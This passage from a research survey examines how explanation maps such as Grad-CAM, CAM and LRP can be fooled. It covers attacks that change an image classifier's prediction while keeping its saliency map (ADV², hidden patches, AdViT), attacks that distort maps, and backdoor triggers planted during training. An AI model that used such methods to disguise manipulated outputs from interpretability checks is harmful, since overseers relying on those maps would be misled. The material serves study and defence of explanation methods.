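Here $\tilde{x}$ is the image with the patch on it, and $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the network becomes more confident in the target class $t$. The second term measures the share of the Grad-CAM map that lies inside the patch. In this term, $\hat{G}^{t}$ is the map for $t$, scaled to add up to 1, $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to hiding the patch. The table compares ordinary patches with these hidden ones.

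| Network | Heat in patch, ordinary | Heat in patch, hidden | Target class reached, ordinary | Target class reached, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19-BN | 76.26% | 6.80% | 99.98% | 77.88% |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9% | 8.2% | 100% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.3% | 5.3% | 99.9% | 93.6% |
| VGG-19 with supervised attention | 37.90% | 3.2% | 94.34% | 94.70% |

Hiding the patch reduced the number of successful attacks on VGG19-BN by more than a fifth. Even if the 6.80% average includes failed attempts, the average for successful ones can't exceed 8.7%, about what an even map would give. The reduction was smaller on ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, which Subramanya and colleagues tested on 5,000 images with the patch in the top-right corner.

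The developers of the last network in the table had trained it with outlines of objects to make its Grad-CAM maps more accurate. This extra training gave no protection, although in theory it made the network harder to attack, and hiding the patch did not make the attack less successful. The network recognises the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, a smaller collection of photographs, and the attacker always aimed for the class to which the network gave the lowest probability.

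An unusually dark corner might itself make a viewer suspicious, so Subramanya and colleagues made another version of the attack for VGG19-BN that encourages heat in the opposite top corner. The patch received 14.99% of the heat and the opposite corner 7.57%, so neither stood out much. The attack still reached its target class in 83.5% of images.

Subramanya and colleagues also trained universal patches, each of which has to work on images the attacker has never seen. For the network with supervised attention, they made one patch per class. They report that the share of heat inside these patches averaged 69.58% for ordinary patches and 0.9% for hidden ones.

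The averages conceal two classes for which Grad-CAM missed the patch almost entirely. The ordinary patch for "bus" forced that class in 92.6% of images and received 0.0% of the heat. The ordinary patch for "potted plant" worked in 98.7% of images and received 1.1%. The share was 16.9% for "horse" and at least 47.7% for the other 17 classes. Grad-CAM can therefore miss a known cause even when nobody has optimised the patch to escape it, although it found the patch for most classes. Grad-CAM removes negative values, so a share of zero could also mean that the whole map was blank, but a blank map still misses the patch.

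### Heat outside the patch

Grad-CAM heat outside the patch may still come from the patch, because late-layer cells respond to pixels well beyond their own blocks. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) calculates the size of this effect for a variant of VGG-16. The top 5 of the 14 rows in the last grid cover 80 rows of pixels on the enlarged map but respond to 170, so a cell reaches about 90 pixels beyond its own block. By that count, a patch 64 pixels wide in the corner can affect 100 of the 196 cells.

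For ResNet-34, the objection is very probably right. In a ResNet, a Grad-CAM map from the last convolutional layer accounts for the logit, apart from the bias and the removed negative values. If only 8.2% of the heat lies over the patch, the other 92% of the positive support for the target class passed through cells elsewhere in the grid. Most of that support must have come from the patch, alone or in combination with the scene, because the attacker changed nothing else and the target class was random.

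On this account, Grad-CAM describes the last layer correctly, and the error arises when software enlarges the grid and lays it over the photograph as if each cell depended only on the block beneath it. That explains the miss, but the picture is just as misleading, because someone who sees heat on the dog will look for the cause there rather than in the corner, where it is.

Occlusion mapping offers a partial check because it works on the pixels themselves and does not depend on Grad-CAM's late-layer grid. It slides a small box across the image and records how far the target class's score falls at each position. On the network with supervised attention, ordinary patches received 80.44% of the heat in occlusion maps, while patches hidden from Grad-CAM received 31.59%. Subramanya and colleagues present this as evidence that the attack transfers to another method.

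It transfers only in part. The 31.59% share is nearly four times what an even map would put in the patch, and about ten times the 3.2% that Grad-CAM gave hidden patches on the same network. The fall from 80.44% may also be partly accurate. If a hidden patch works by changing how the network responds to the rest of the picture, then covering the rest should lower the score too. A user who drew both maps would often have had a reason to look at the corner.

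### Finding a confined edit

In a patch test, the edit is always in the same corner and looks nothing like the photograph. Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, varied the location and made the edit hard to see. They divided each of 112 photographs into regions by colour, then used BIM to attack the ten largest regions one at a time, always trying to make the network Inception v3 predict "wolf spider". This gave 608 successful adversarial examples, often several from the same photograph, so a method could not find the edit each time just by marking the most prominent object.

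Göpfert and colleagues tested the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and LIME, but not Grad-CAM or LRP. For each example, they took the parts of the image that LIME ranked highest, from one part up to twenty, and marked the same number of pixels with each of the other methods. They then compared the marked area with the edited region by intersection over union and ranked the three methods from 1 (best) to 3. The average rank was 1.36 for LIME, 2.06 for Guided Backpropagation and 2.58 for the plain gradient. All three did clearly better than random pixels.

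Ranks don't show how much of the edit each method found. LIME also had an advantage because it marks whole image segments and the edits filled whole segments, although the two sets of segments came from different algorithms. Guided Backpropagation, which ranked second, may have been responding to the texture that the attack added rather than to the texture's effect on the prediction, since Sixt and colleagues showed that its maps hardly depend on a network's upper layers.

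Every method also marked pixels outside the edited region. Göpfert and colleagues expected this, because an attack only moves the prediction from one label to another and pixels elsewhere "can still contribute to both". The first spider example above has the same problem. Most of their photographs presumably gave little support to the label "wolf spider", but they did not measure how much of the label's final score came from the edit.

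Grad-CAM does have results from a similar test, in which researchers planted the cause during training. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) added a small square, called a trigger, to some training images and gave them all the same false label. The trained network then predicted that label whenever the trigger appeared, a hidden rule known as a backdoor. The researchers drew a box around the brightest area of each map and compared it with the trigger. They also restored the original pixels inside the box and checked whether the correct label came back.

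Grad-CAM's results depended heavily on the network. With a 40-by-40-pixel trigger in the corner, restoring the pixels in Grad-CAM's box brought back the correct label in 100% of cases on ResNet-50 but only 13% on VGG-16. Lin and colleagues explain that the map on ResNet-50 covered the whole trigger, while the maps on VGG-16 and AlexNet highlighted only a small area inside it, so enough of the trigger remained to keep the false label.

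Overlap alone would have understated how well the box located the trigger. For a 20-by-20-pixel trigger on ResNet-50, the intersection over union was 0.16, yet restoring the box worked every time. A box with that score that contains the whole trigger must cover about 2,500 pixels, or roughly 50 by 50. The box was in the right place but too big, which is natural for a grid whose cells are 32 pixels wide.

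*Explainability Matters* (2021) also found that adding a trigger to medical images changed the Grad-CAM map of DenseNet-121. A map from a middle layer located the trigger more precisely than one from the last convolutional layer.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, object that Lin and colleagues' test does not guarantee that the planted trigger alone caused the change in prediction. They still approve of the basic idea and build their own test on it. Restoring pixels from the clean photograph, instead of blacking them out, produces images of a kind the network saw in training. The network has never seen blacked-out images, so its response to them may reveal little about the original prediction.

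### Networks that cannot use part of the image

Researchers can also test for the opposite error, where a heatmap highlights pixels that had no influence, by cutting part of the image off from the output. This answers the objection about distant cells too, because researchers can work out exactly which pixels the output can't depend on.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a variant of VGG-16 on ImageNet so that it could not use the bottom of the image. During training, they kept the first fully connected layer's weights for the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in the last feature grid at zero. The network put the correct class first for 66.5% of images, compared with 71.5% when those weights were not fixed at zero. After accounting for the pixels that could affect the remaining cells, they found that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, could not affect the output.

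They then made 200 test images, each with one animal at the top and another of the same kind in the blocked strip. They made half by cutting and pasting from photographs and half with an image generator. For each map, they divided the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared values) of the part in the blocked strip by that of the whole map.

| Method | Heat in the blocked strip, pasted images | Heat in the blocked strip, generated images |
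|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

By this measure an even map would score 49%, the square root of 24%. Grad-CAM therefore put less heat in the strip than an even map would, but far more than a faithful map, which would put none there. The other methods in the table are variants of Grad-CAM. All except HiResCAM give each feature map a single weight, so a feature map that is useful at the top of the image also adds heat at the bottom.

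Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a version of this for a network with one convolutional layer, one linear layer and random weights. If the lower half of the linear layer's weights are zero and there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image activates the filters, including in the blocked half. The theorem covers only the network before training, so they needed the experiment.

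HiResCAM's perfect score does not reflect the opposite error, which is leaving out pixels the network could use. Its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although the network was unable to use only the bottom 24%. It could use the pixels in between because the upper cells respond to them. The same mismatch between cells and pixels can keep an adversarial patch from showing up in a Grad-CAM map, and it occurs even with exact weights and no attacker.

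Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, removed the mismatch altogether. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and passed each one through the convolutional layers separately. Each photograph had its own classification layers, so a logit for the top-left photograph could not depend on the other three. They put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners to see whether a method would highlight an object that the network recognised but did not use for the top-left logit.

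Grad-CAM highlighted both copies, again because it uses a single weight for each feature map. Rao and colleagues found this on VGG-19 and ResNet-152. Averaging gradients does no harm in an ordinary ResNet, but disconnecting three quarters of the grid makes the gradients unequal and creates the problem that the test detects. The ResNet-152 result therefore shows a real error on the altered network, but is weak evidence about how Grad-CAM performs on a normal one.

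LRP did almost perfectly in this test. Rao and colleagues used the proportional rule with a stabilising constant in the fully connected layers, the z-plus rule in the convolutional layers, and the usual variant for the pixels. In another test, the network processed the four photographs together, each showing a different class, and this version of LRP again put most of its positive relevance on the correct photograph.

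Rao and colleagues' explanation mostly reconciles this result with the finding that z-plus maps are the same for every class. The proportional rule separates the photographs near the output, and the z-plus rule then carries that separation down to the pixels without reversing any signs. When they gave positive contributions little or no extra weight, the pixel maps located the right photograph poorly. Like other composite rules, this one can separate distant parts of an image without separating two classes whose evidence lies on the same animal.

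Rao and colleagues warn that the z-plus rule, their best performer, can produce very different maps for two networks that compute exactly the same function. Such a network can be constructed so that pixels with no influence on the logit receive high relevance. The researchers regard passing their test as necessary for a good method but not sufficient, because the test doesn't check which parts of the correct photograph the map highlights.

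### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, made a test that measures the importance of an object's individual parts. They generated computer-rendered images of 50 invented bird species, each defined by a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They could then render the same scene again without the beak, and the drop in the logit shows how much the beak mattered. Half of the training images also had parts removed at random, so a bird without a beak was within the training distribution.

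Three of the measurements by Hesse and colleagues concern changed predictions. The first removes all the parts that a map marks as important and counts how often the prediction changes. The second removes one part at a time and correlates the drop in the logit with the heat on that part. The third compares maps for two classes on the same image. It uses two wrong species that each share two parts with the bird, with no part in common between the pairs, and checks whether each pair is brighter in the map for the species that shares it than in the map for the other. This test includes only images on which the network itself responds to the parts in this way.

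The table gives the results for Grad-CAM on three networks and for Chefer, Gur and Wolf's version of LRP, which uses gradients of the attention weights. Hesse and colleagues rescaled the correlations to run from 0 to 1, but the table shows them on the usual scale of −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation.

| Method | Network | Prediction changes without the marked parts | Correlation with the effect of each part | Correct comparisons between two classes |
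|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | 93% | 0.50 | 93% |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 69% | 0.10 | 78% |
| Grad-CAM | ViT-B/16 | 68% | 0.40 | 48% |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf's LRP | ViT-B/16 | 89% | 0.48 | 95% |

On VGG-16, Grad-CAM found the parts that decided the prediction and told classes apart, but on the vision transformer its comparisons between classes were no better than guessing. A Grad-CAM map on that network would be unreliable evidence of a changed prediction, whatever caused the change. Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method was right 95% of the time on the same network, which supports the claim that its maps are class-specific.

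The low correlation on ResNet-50 shows that a map can account for a logit cell by cell and still give almost no indication of which part of the bird mattered most. Hesse and colleagues suspect that coarse maps score poorly because the parts are small. The network itself may also contribute to the low correlation, since the methods that work on any network generally scored lower on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16.

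The highest correlation in the study was only 0.58, for a method called RISE on the vision transformer. The correlations may be low partly because the test removes one part at a time, which assumes that the parts act separately. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a species, removing either one hardly lowers the logit, so a map that highlights both looks wrong even though the network uses both.

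### From constructed cases to ordinary photographs

The experimenter in each of these tests knows what the output depended on, so a miss is a real miss, within the limits of the design. The rates above do not show how often Grad-CAM or LRP misses the cause on an ordinary photograph, because the tests use unusual cases. An attacker chose the hidden patches because they defeat the map, the blocked network has a defect that no ordinary classifier has, and the invented birds are simple cartoons. Hesse and colleagues accept that their images do not fully represent natural ones and recommend testing on natural images as well.

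For natural images, however, the cause of the prediction is again unknown, so researchers usually compare the maps with boxes or outlines that people have drawn around the object. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that these are only a proxy for the cause. If a classifier recognises a boat by the water around it, a faithful map will highlight the water and get a low score.

Recent work therefore still uses constructed images. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position, and the test images use backgrounds that the network has not seen. Only the shape then reliably indicates the class, so it is reasonable to treat its outline as the correct map. Many of the shapes are very small, to make the test hard for coarse maps.

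*Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) reports an intersection over union of 30.7% for Grad-CAM on a synthetic dataset, compared with 91.4% for the paper's own method, which is based on a generative network. The paper attributes the gap to a lack of fine detail in Grad-CAM's maps. As with the small triggers on ResNet-50, a map that is in the right place but too broad can get a score this low, so the score doesn't measure how often Grad-CAM misses the cause.

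## Attacks designed to change the prediction and keep the map

A patch hidden from Grad-CAM is one kind of dual attack. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues developed a more general kind, ADV², which spreads a faint edit over the whole image and can target any map the attacker chooses. The attacker usually chooses the clean image's map, so the network gives a new answer with the old explanation. ADV² is a demanding test of explanation methods because it searches directly for maps that don't reflect the changed prediction.

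### One loss for the class and one for the map

ADV² looks for an image $x$ that solves

$$\min_x\; -\log p_t(x) + \lambda\,\lVert g(x) - m_t\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i |x_i - x_i^{\circ}| \le \epsilon$$

The first term falls as $p_t(x)$, the probability of the target class $t$, rises. The second term adds up the squared differences between the explanation method's map for the edited image, $g(x)$, and the attacker's target map, $m_t$. The constraint keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its value in the clean image $x^{\circ}$. Zhang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

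The number $\lambda$ sets how much the map counts. Suppose one edit gives the target class a probability of 0.99 with a squared map distance of 6, and another gives it 0.95 with a squared distance of 1. The first terms are 0.010 and 0.051. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the totals are 0.61 and 0.15, so minimizing the total favors the second edit, which has slightly lower confidence but a much closer map. With $\lambda = 0$ only the prediction counts, and the attack becomes ordinary PGD.

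The search uses the same small, bounded steps as PGD. Zhang and colleagues found it more efficient to run several hundred ordinary steps first and add the map term afterwards. Some explanation methods also needed special treatment:

- Gradient maps are hard to steer because a ReLU network is made of linear pieces. The slope stays constant within each piece, so a tiny change to a pixel gives the search no hint of how the map will respond. The attack therefore replaces the ReLU's slope with a smooth approximation during the search.
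- For MASK, the attack alternates between updating the map and updating the image.
- For RTS, the attack needed an extra term to steer the internal features of the network that draws the map.

### Results on photographs and skin lesions

Zhang and colleagues tested ADV² on the same 1,000 ImageNet images and two networks as their plain PGD baseline, again with random target classes. The attack changed the prediction to the target class for 96% to 100% of images, depending on the network and the explanation method, and the average probability of that class was at least 0.98. The table gives the average L1 distance between the clean and attacked maps.

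| Method | ResNet-50, plain PGD | ResNet-50, ADV² | DenseNet-169, plain PGD | DenseNet-169, ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues say the distances are more than 60% lower than under plain PGD for every method. The rounded figures give a reduction of about 55% for gradient maps on DenseNet-169, but the reduction for CAM is about 77% on one network and 87% on the other. They don't report how far random noise of the same size would move the maps, so it is unclear whether a CAM distance of 0.05 is more or less than a harmless edit would cause.

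The bright areas of the clean and attacked maps had an average intersection over union above 0.5 for every method, and above 0.9 for RTS. Zhang and colleagues took the 0.5 threshold from object detection, where it separates hits from misses. It is a lenient standard for calling a map unchanged, because two bright areas of equal size with a score of 0.5 share only two-thirds of their pixels.

The main experiments used CAM, but an appendix covers Grad-CAM. The attack succeeded on every image with an average confidence of 0.98, and the map distance was 0.07, compared with 0.22 for plain PGD. Grad-CAM's weights hardly change when pixels change slightly, so the attack worked by changing the feature maps that the weights multiply.

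Zhang and colleagues did not test LRP, but they expect the attack to extend to it because they regard LRP as equivalent to a gradient method. That equivalence roughly holds for the proportional rule but not for the z-plus rule, whose maps barely depend on the explained class. To keep a z-plus map, an attacker might need little more than an ordinary attack that leaves the early layers alone, but nobody in this line of work has measured that.

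In a medical example, the classifier sorted photographs of skin lesions into seven conditions with a weighted accuracy of 82.27%. ADV² reduced the distance between the CAM maps of the original and attacked images from 0.25 under plain PGD to 0.06, and the overlap exceeded 0.62 for all four methods. A doctor who checked only whether the map covered the lesion would have had no reason to doubt the new diagnosis.

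Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of the attack that shifts pixels slightly out of place instead of changing their values. The maps again stayed much closer to the maps for the clean images than they did after an ordinary pixel-shifting attack. MASK resisted this version better than the other methods did.

### The gap between prediction and explanation

Zhang and colleagues attribute the attack's ability to change the prediction without changing its explanation to a "prediction-interpretation gap", meaning that an explanation method captures only part of what the classifier does. CAM uses the features of a late layer but doesn't account for how the pixels produced them. MASK tests how the output responds to covering parts of the image but doesn't examine the internal features. An attacker therefore has to keep constant only the aspect of the network's behaviour that the method uses.

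The first test used the random patches mentioned earlier as target maps, bright inside the patch and dark outside. The attack still reached the target class for at least 99% of images. The CAM maps were 0.04 from the random target and 0.50 from the clean map, so the attacker had almost complete control over them. Control over gradient maps was much weaker; they were 0.10 from the target and 0.16 from the clean map. A second test used the map of a different photograph from a third class as the target, and the attack reached its target class every time.

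They also tested edits made against one explanation method by drawing maps with the others. The table shows the L1 distance between clean and attacked maps on ResNet-50. Rows are the methods that drew the maps, and columns are the attacks.

| Map drawn by | Attack on gradient maps | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS | Plain PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
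| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

An edit that kept one method's map usually failed to keep another's. In five of the twelve pairings of different methods, the second map moved further than under plain PGD. Edits made against CAM were the exception, as they also reduced the change in MASK maps by about a third and in RTS maps by about two-fifths, which suggests that these methods have something in common. Low transfer doesn't show that using several methods together is safe, because the attacker optimised against only one at a time.

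The low transfer fits the diagnosis, but a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that a map is wrong. Consider a classifier that averages each feature map over a grid of four cells. On the clean image, the "flower" channel has the value 4 in the top left cell, and the "spider" channel is empty. An attack empties the "flower" channel and puts 4 in the top left cell of the "spider" channel. The CAM map for the predicted class is (1, 0, 0, 0) both times. Both maps are correct, because the "spider" score comes from the same cell as the "flower" score did.

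CAM's map on ResNet-50 has only 49 cells, while the attacker can adjust about 150,000 pixel values, which leaves plenty of room to change the prediction and keep the map. The random patches show that an attacker can place late-layer evidence for a class almost anywhere. CAM may still locate that evidence correctly in the last layer, even if the pixels responsible lie elsewhere.

The diagnosis is more convincing for RTS. After training, its second network produces maps without using the classifier, so an attacker can manipulate the two separately. RTS also had the smallest map distances under attack.

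### A bound that does not prevent the attack

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a limit on the attack. They used integrated gradients, a method that compares an image $x$ with a baseline image $\bar{x}$, such as a black one. It gives pixel $i$ the score

$$m_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + s(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, ds$$

Each pixel's score is the difference between its values in the two images, multiplied by the average slope of the output $f$ with respect to that pixel along the straight path between them. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness.

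Suppose a classifier has two classes, and $f$ is the probability of the positive one. An attacker starts from a clean image $x^{\circ}$ of the negative class and produces an image $x^*$ that the network calls positive. Zhang and colleagues take the clean image as the baseline and write $\Delta m_i$ for the score of pixel $i$ in the attacked image. Completeness then gives

$$f(x^*) - f(x^{\circ}) = \sum_i \Delta m_i \;\le\; \sum_i |\Delta m_i|$$

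The change in the prediction is therefore at most the total change in attribution. If three pixels have scores of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2, the probability rises by 0.9 and the total change in attribution is 1.3. The two are equal only if no score is negative.

A user wouldn't normally take the clean image as the baseline. The user would see two maps, both drawn against the same fixed baseline. Zhang and colleagues treat their version as a stand-in for the difference between these maps. For a fixed class the stand-in isn't needed, because subtracting the two completeness equations cancels the baseline:

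$$\sum_i (m_i^* - m_i^{\circ}) = [f(x^*) - f(\bar{x})] - [f(x^{\circ}) - f(\bar{x})] = f(x^*) - f(x^{\circ})$$

The same inequality therefore holds for the maps a user would see. The reasoning also applies to LRP, with the logit in place of the probability, whenever the LRP rule conserves total relevance.

But the bound sets only a minimum, which can be tiny. A change of 0.9 spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values is about 0.000006 for each. If a clean map contains large positive and negative scores whose absolute values total 20, an extra 0.9 adds less than 5%. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that a successful attack may need to change the map by much less than would expose it. They add that an attacker could use a method that relies less on gradients.

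The bound also applies only while the explained class stays the same. Suppose the network gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 on the clean image and "positive" a probability of 0.95 on the attacked one, and gives each 0.5 on the baseline. The map for the predicted class adds up to 0.45 both times, so completeness no longer requires the map to change. Normalising the map also removes the constraint, because it discards the total.

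Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to other methods that pass a signal backward through the network. The argument doesn't apply to plain gradient maps, whose values need not add up to the output. Zhang and colleagues give a more direct reason why gradient maps had the lowest overlap under ADV². The attack relies on the gradient to change the prediction, so it can hardly leave the gradient unchanged.

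### Maps for two classes at once

*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) argues that such attacks looked easy to hide in earlier work by Zhang and colleagues and by Subramanya and colleagues because that work compared maps for only one class. Hiding an attack becomes hard when the comparison covers two classes, especially if the network was confident about the clean image.

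When a method's maps add up to the logit, an attack that changes the prediction must also change the map for the old class, the new class or both. Suppose the "flower" logit is 12 and the "spider" logit is 7 on the clean image, and an attack changes them to 9 and 9.1. The "flower" logit has fallen by 3 and the "spider" logit has risen by 2.1, and these changes must add up to more than the original lead of 5 for "spider" to overtake "flower". The total change in each map is at least as large as the change in its logit, so the two maps together must also change by more than 5.

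The attacker can choose which logit to move, but the two logits must move enough in total to change the prediction. In the four-cell example, the map for the predicted class stays the same, but the "flower" map goes blank and the "spider" map lights up. Someone who drew both maps for both images would see the attack immediately.

This test is stronger than looking at the predicted class alone, but it needs the raw values. If some "flower" evidence had remained in the top left cell, the normalised "flower" map would look the same as before. On a map with many pixels, an attacker could also spread the required change so that each pixel changes only slightly.

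### One edit for many images

ADV² computes a new edit for every image. In *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024) looked for a single edit that changes the prediction on most images and preserves their maps. They trained a generator network to turn random noise into such edits, using a loss with one term for the prediction and one for the distance between maps. Once the edit fools the classifier well enough, the first term no longer affects training, and further updates only reduce the distance between maps.

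The table shows their results for Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121. "Fooled" is the share of images whose prediction changed, and IoU is the intersection over union of the clean and attacked maps. The first two rows are ordinary universal attacks, one built up image by image and one made by a generator. The last row is the better of the two joint versions at keeping the map.

| Attack | ImageNet, fooled | ImageNet, IoU | Chest X-rays, fooled | Chest X-rays, IoU | Scenes, fooled | Scenes, IoU |
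|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, image by image | 78.4% | 0.36 | 75.2% | 0.44 | 46.8% | 0.55 |
| Ordinary, generator | 77.0% | 0.46 | 79.2% | 0.47 | 53.1% | 0.53 |
| Joint | 77.5% | 0.51 | 81.1% | 0.54 | 50.6% | 0.57 |

The joint attack preserved the Grad-CAM maps only slightly better than the ordinary generator did. On ImageNet, it raised the overlap from 0.46 to 0.51, a gain half the size of the difference between the two ordinary attacks. Ning and colleagues describe the joint attack's maps as indistinguishable from clean ones, which seems inconsistent with bright areas that overlap by about half. RTS was easier to control, as it was for ADV², and its overlap on ImageNet reached 0.74.

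Ning and colleagues also adapted their method to make a separate edit for each image. The overlap between Grad-CAM maps rose from 0.55 under plain PGD to 0.65 on ResNet-18, and from 0.57 to 0.66 on DenseNet-121. Plain PGD already passed the 0.5 threshold Zhang and colleagues set for a plausible map. A dual attack should therefore be judged by its improvement over an ordinary one, which was about 0.1 here.

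### Vision transformers and networks seen only from outside

Recent dual attacks give the first direct evidence about relevance propagation. In *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2025) attacked nine vision transformers with a method called AdViT. Its loss resembles that of ADV², but AdViT applies the network's final classifier to the output of every block and tries to cause an error at each one. Any wrong class can count as a success.

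The tests of the AdViT attack used Chefer, Gur and Wolf's version of LRP and a second explanation method, IA-RED², which uses small modules inside the transformer to score how informative each image patch is. AdViT changed the prediction on all 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and the clean and attacked maps had an overlap above 0.8 for every network and both methods. Plain PGD gave much lower overlaps.

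The result for Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method matters more than the one for IA-RED², because the test with invented birds showed that its maps depend on the class. An attacker can therefore make a map insensitive to a changed prediction even when the method is class-discriminative. The unchanged maps from IA-RED² are less surprising, because it scores patches without reference to any class.

The attacker didn't choose the wrong classes, so they may have been similar to the right ones. Abdukhamidov and colleagues also don't report maps for the old and new class on the same image. Their result shows that AdViT kept the map better than plain PGD did, but not whether the map was wrong.

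The attacks described so far require full access to the network, whereas a black-box attacker can only submit images and see the output. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) reports a successful black-box dual attack on two classifiers and one explanation method. Abdukhamidov and colleagues did the same for transformers. They used a network they controlled to create image edits, then combined and altered the edits at random until the target network gave a wrong answer.

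The attack succeeded on every image for one pairing of networks, with an average of 150 queries. Across all pairings, the success rate ranged from 82% to 100%, so the abstract's 100% applies only to the best cases. The maps still overlapped by about 0.80, compared with about 0.40 for an ordinary black-box attack.

This result is compatible with the low transfer that Zhang and colleagues found, because they changed the explanation method on the same network, while Abdukhamidov and colleagues changed the network and kept the explanation method. For an attacker, knowing which explanation method a user relies on may therefore matter more than knowing the details of the user's network.

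Zheng, Li and Liu (2026), in *Manipulating the Mind's Eye*, used a dual attack, A-SAGE, to change an LRP map instead of keeping it. A-SAGE lowers the relevance of the patches that mattered most on the clean image and raises the relevance of the background. A third term spreads the transformer's attention more evenly over the image. The cosine similarity between the AttnLRP maps of the clean and attacked images fell to around zero on every network they attacked directly.

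Zheng and colleagues say that the new maps justify the wrong answer. In their main example, several networks mislabel a cup of espresso, and the map for one that labels it "eggnog" highlights the white froth. Their evidence is mostly visual. The loss moves relevance away from the original object, but it has no term that rewards a plausible reason for the new label. Zheng and colleagues also report no similarity scores for an ordinary attack, which might have changed the maps almost as much.

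In one of their measurements, edits made on one transformer and tried on others changed the prediction 76.0% of the time without the two extra terms, and 80.0% with the LRP term added. Moving the relevance away from the object helped to change the prediction. This fits the view that keeping the map constrains the attacker, though ADV² shows that the constraint is often light.

The approach also works on text classifiers. In *AdvChar*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025) fooled them by altering two characters on average, while keeping the explanations similar to the originals. Noppel and colleagues (2023) reported that someone who controls a network's training can also plant a trigger that changes the prediction and leaves the map unchanged.

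### What a purpose-built attack can prove

ADV² uses a gradient search to find edits that change the prediction but keep the map, and it succeeds on nearly every image tested. A familiar-looking map is therefore poor evidence that an image is unaltered when someone has a motive to tamper with it.

These results are much weaker evidence about ordinary errors, because the attacks search for edits that keep the map, while blurred or unusual photographs are not selected that way. Even among adversarial examples, edits that keep a map seem to be uncommon unless someone looks for them. Plain PGD changed CAM maps more than four times as much as ADV² did on ResNet-50, and edits made against one explanation method often changed another method's map as much as plain PGD did.

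Insensitive maps may still be common when a network makes a mistake without being attacked, but the cause would probably be that it confused two classes that share evidence. ADV² targeted random classes, so its success rate can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

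## Attacks that change the map and leave the prediction alone

Most published attacks on saliency methods try to produce fragile maps, which change although the prediction doesn't. These attacks are simpler than dual attacks because the attacker doesn't have to push the image into another class. They are relevant to insensitive maps because a changed map is poor evidence of a changed decision if the map can change completely while the network gives the same answer for the same reasons.

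### Small edits to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for a small edit $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(M(x),\, M(x+\delta)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \;\text{ and the same predicted class}$$

Here $M(x)$ is the map for the predicted class, scaled to add up to 1, and $D$ measures how far two maps differ. There are three versions of $D$, one for each attack. The top-k attack lowers the map's values at the pixels that ranked highest in the original map. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of gravity as far as it can. The targeted attack raises the map's values in a region the attacker chooses. Each attack takes 300 small steps and, among the images that retain the label, keeps the one with the largest change.

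"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested attacks on plain gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, using 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional classifier, had labelled correctly. The attacks never changed the label and barely changed the network's confidence. In one example, the map for "trailer truck" moved from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients were the hardest to attack. A smaller test on 100 images covered deep Taylor decomposition, the derivation behind the z-plus rule.

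The main score was the overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels (about 2% of the image) before and after the edit. This score exaggerates fragility. Random noise that changed each pixel by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 reduced the overlap to less than 30%, although Ghorbani and colleagues note that it did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. The attacks did much more damage than noise, but the overlap alone does not reliably show what a viewer would notice.

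Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, gave the attacker full control over the new map. Their search minimises

$$\lVert h(x') - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert^2$$

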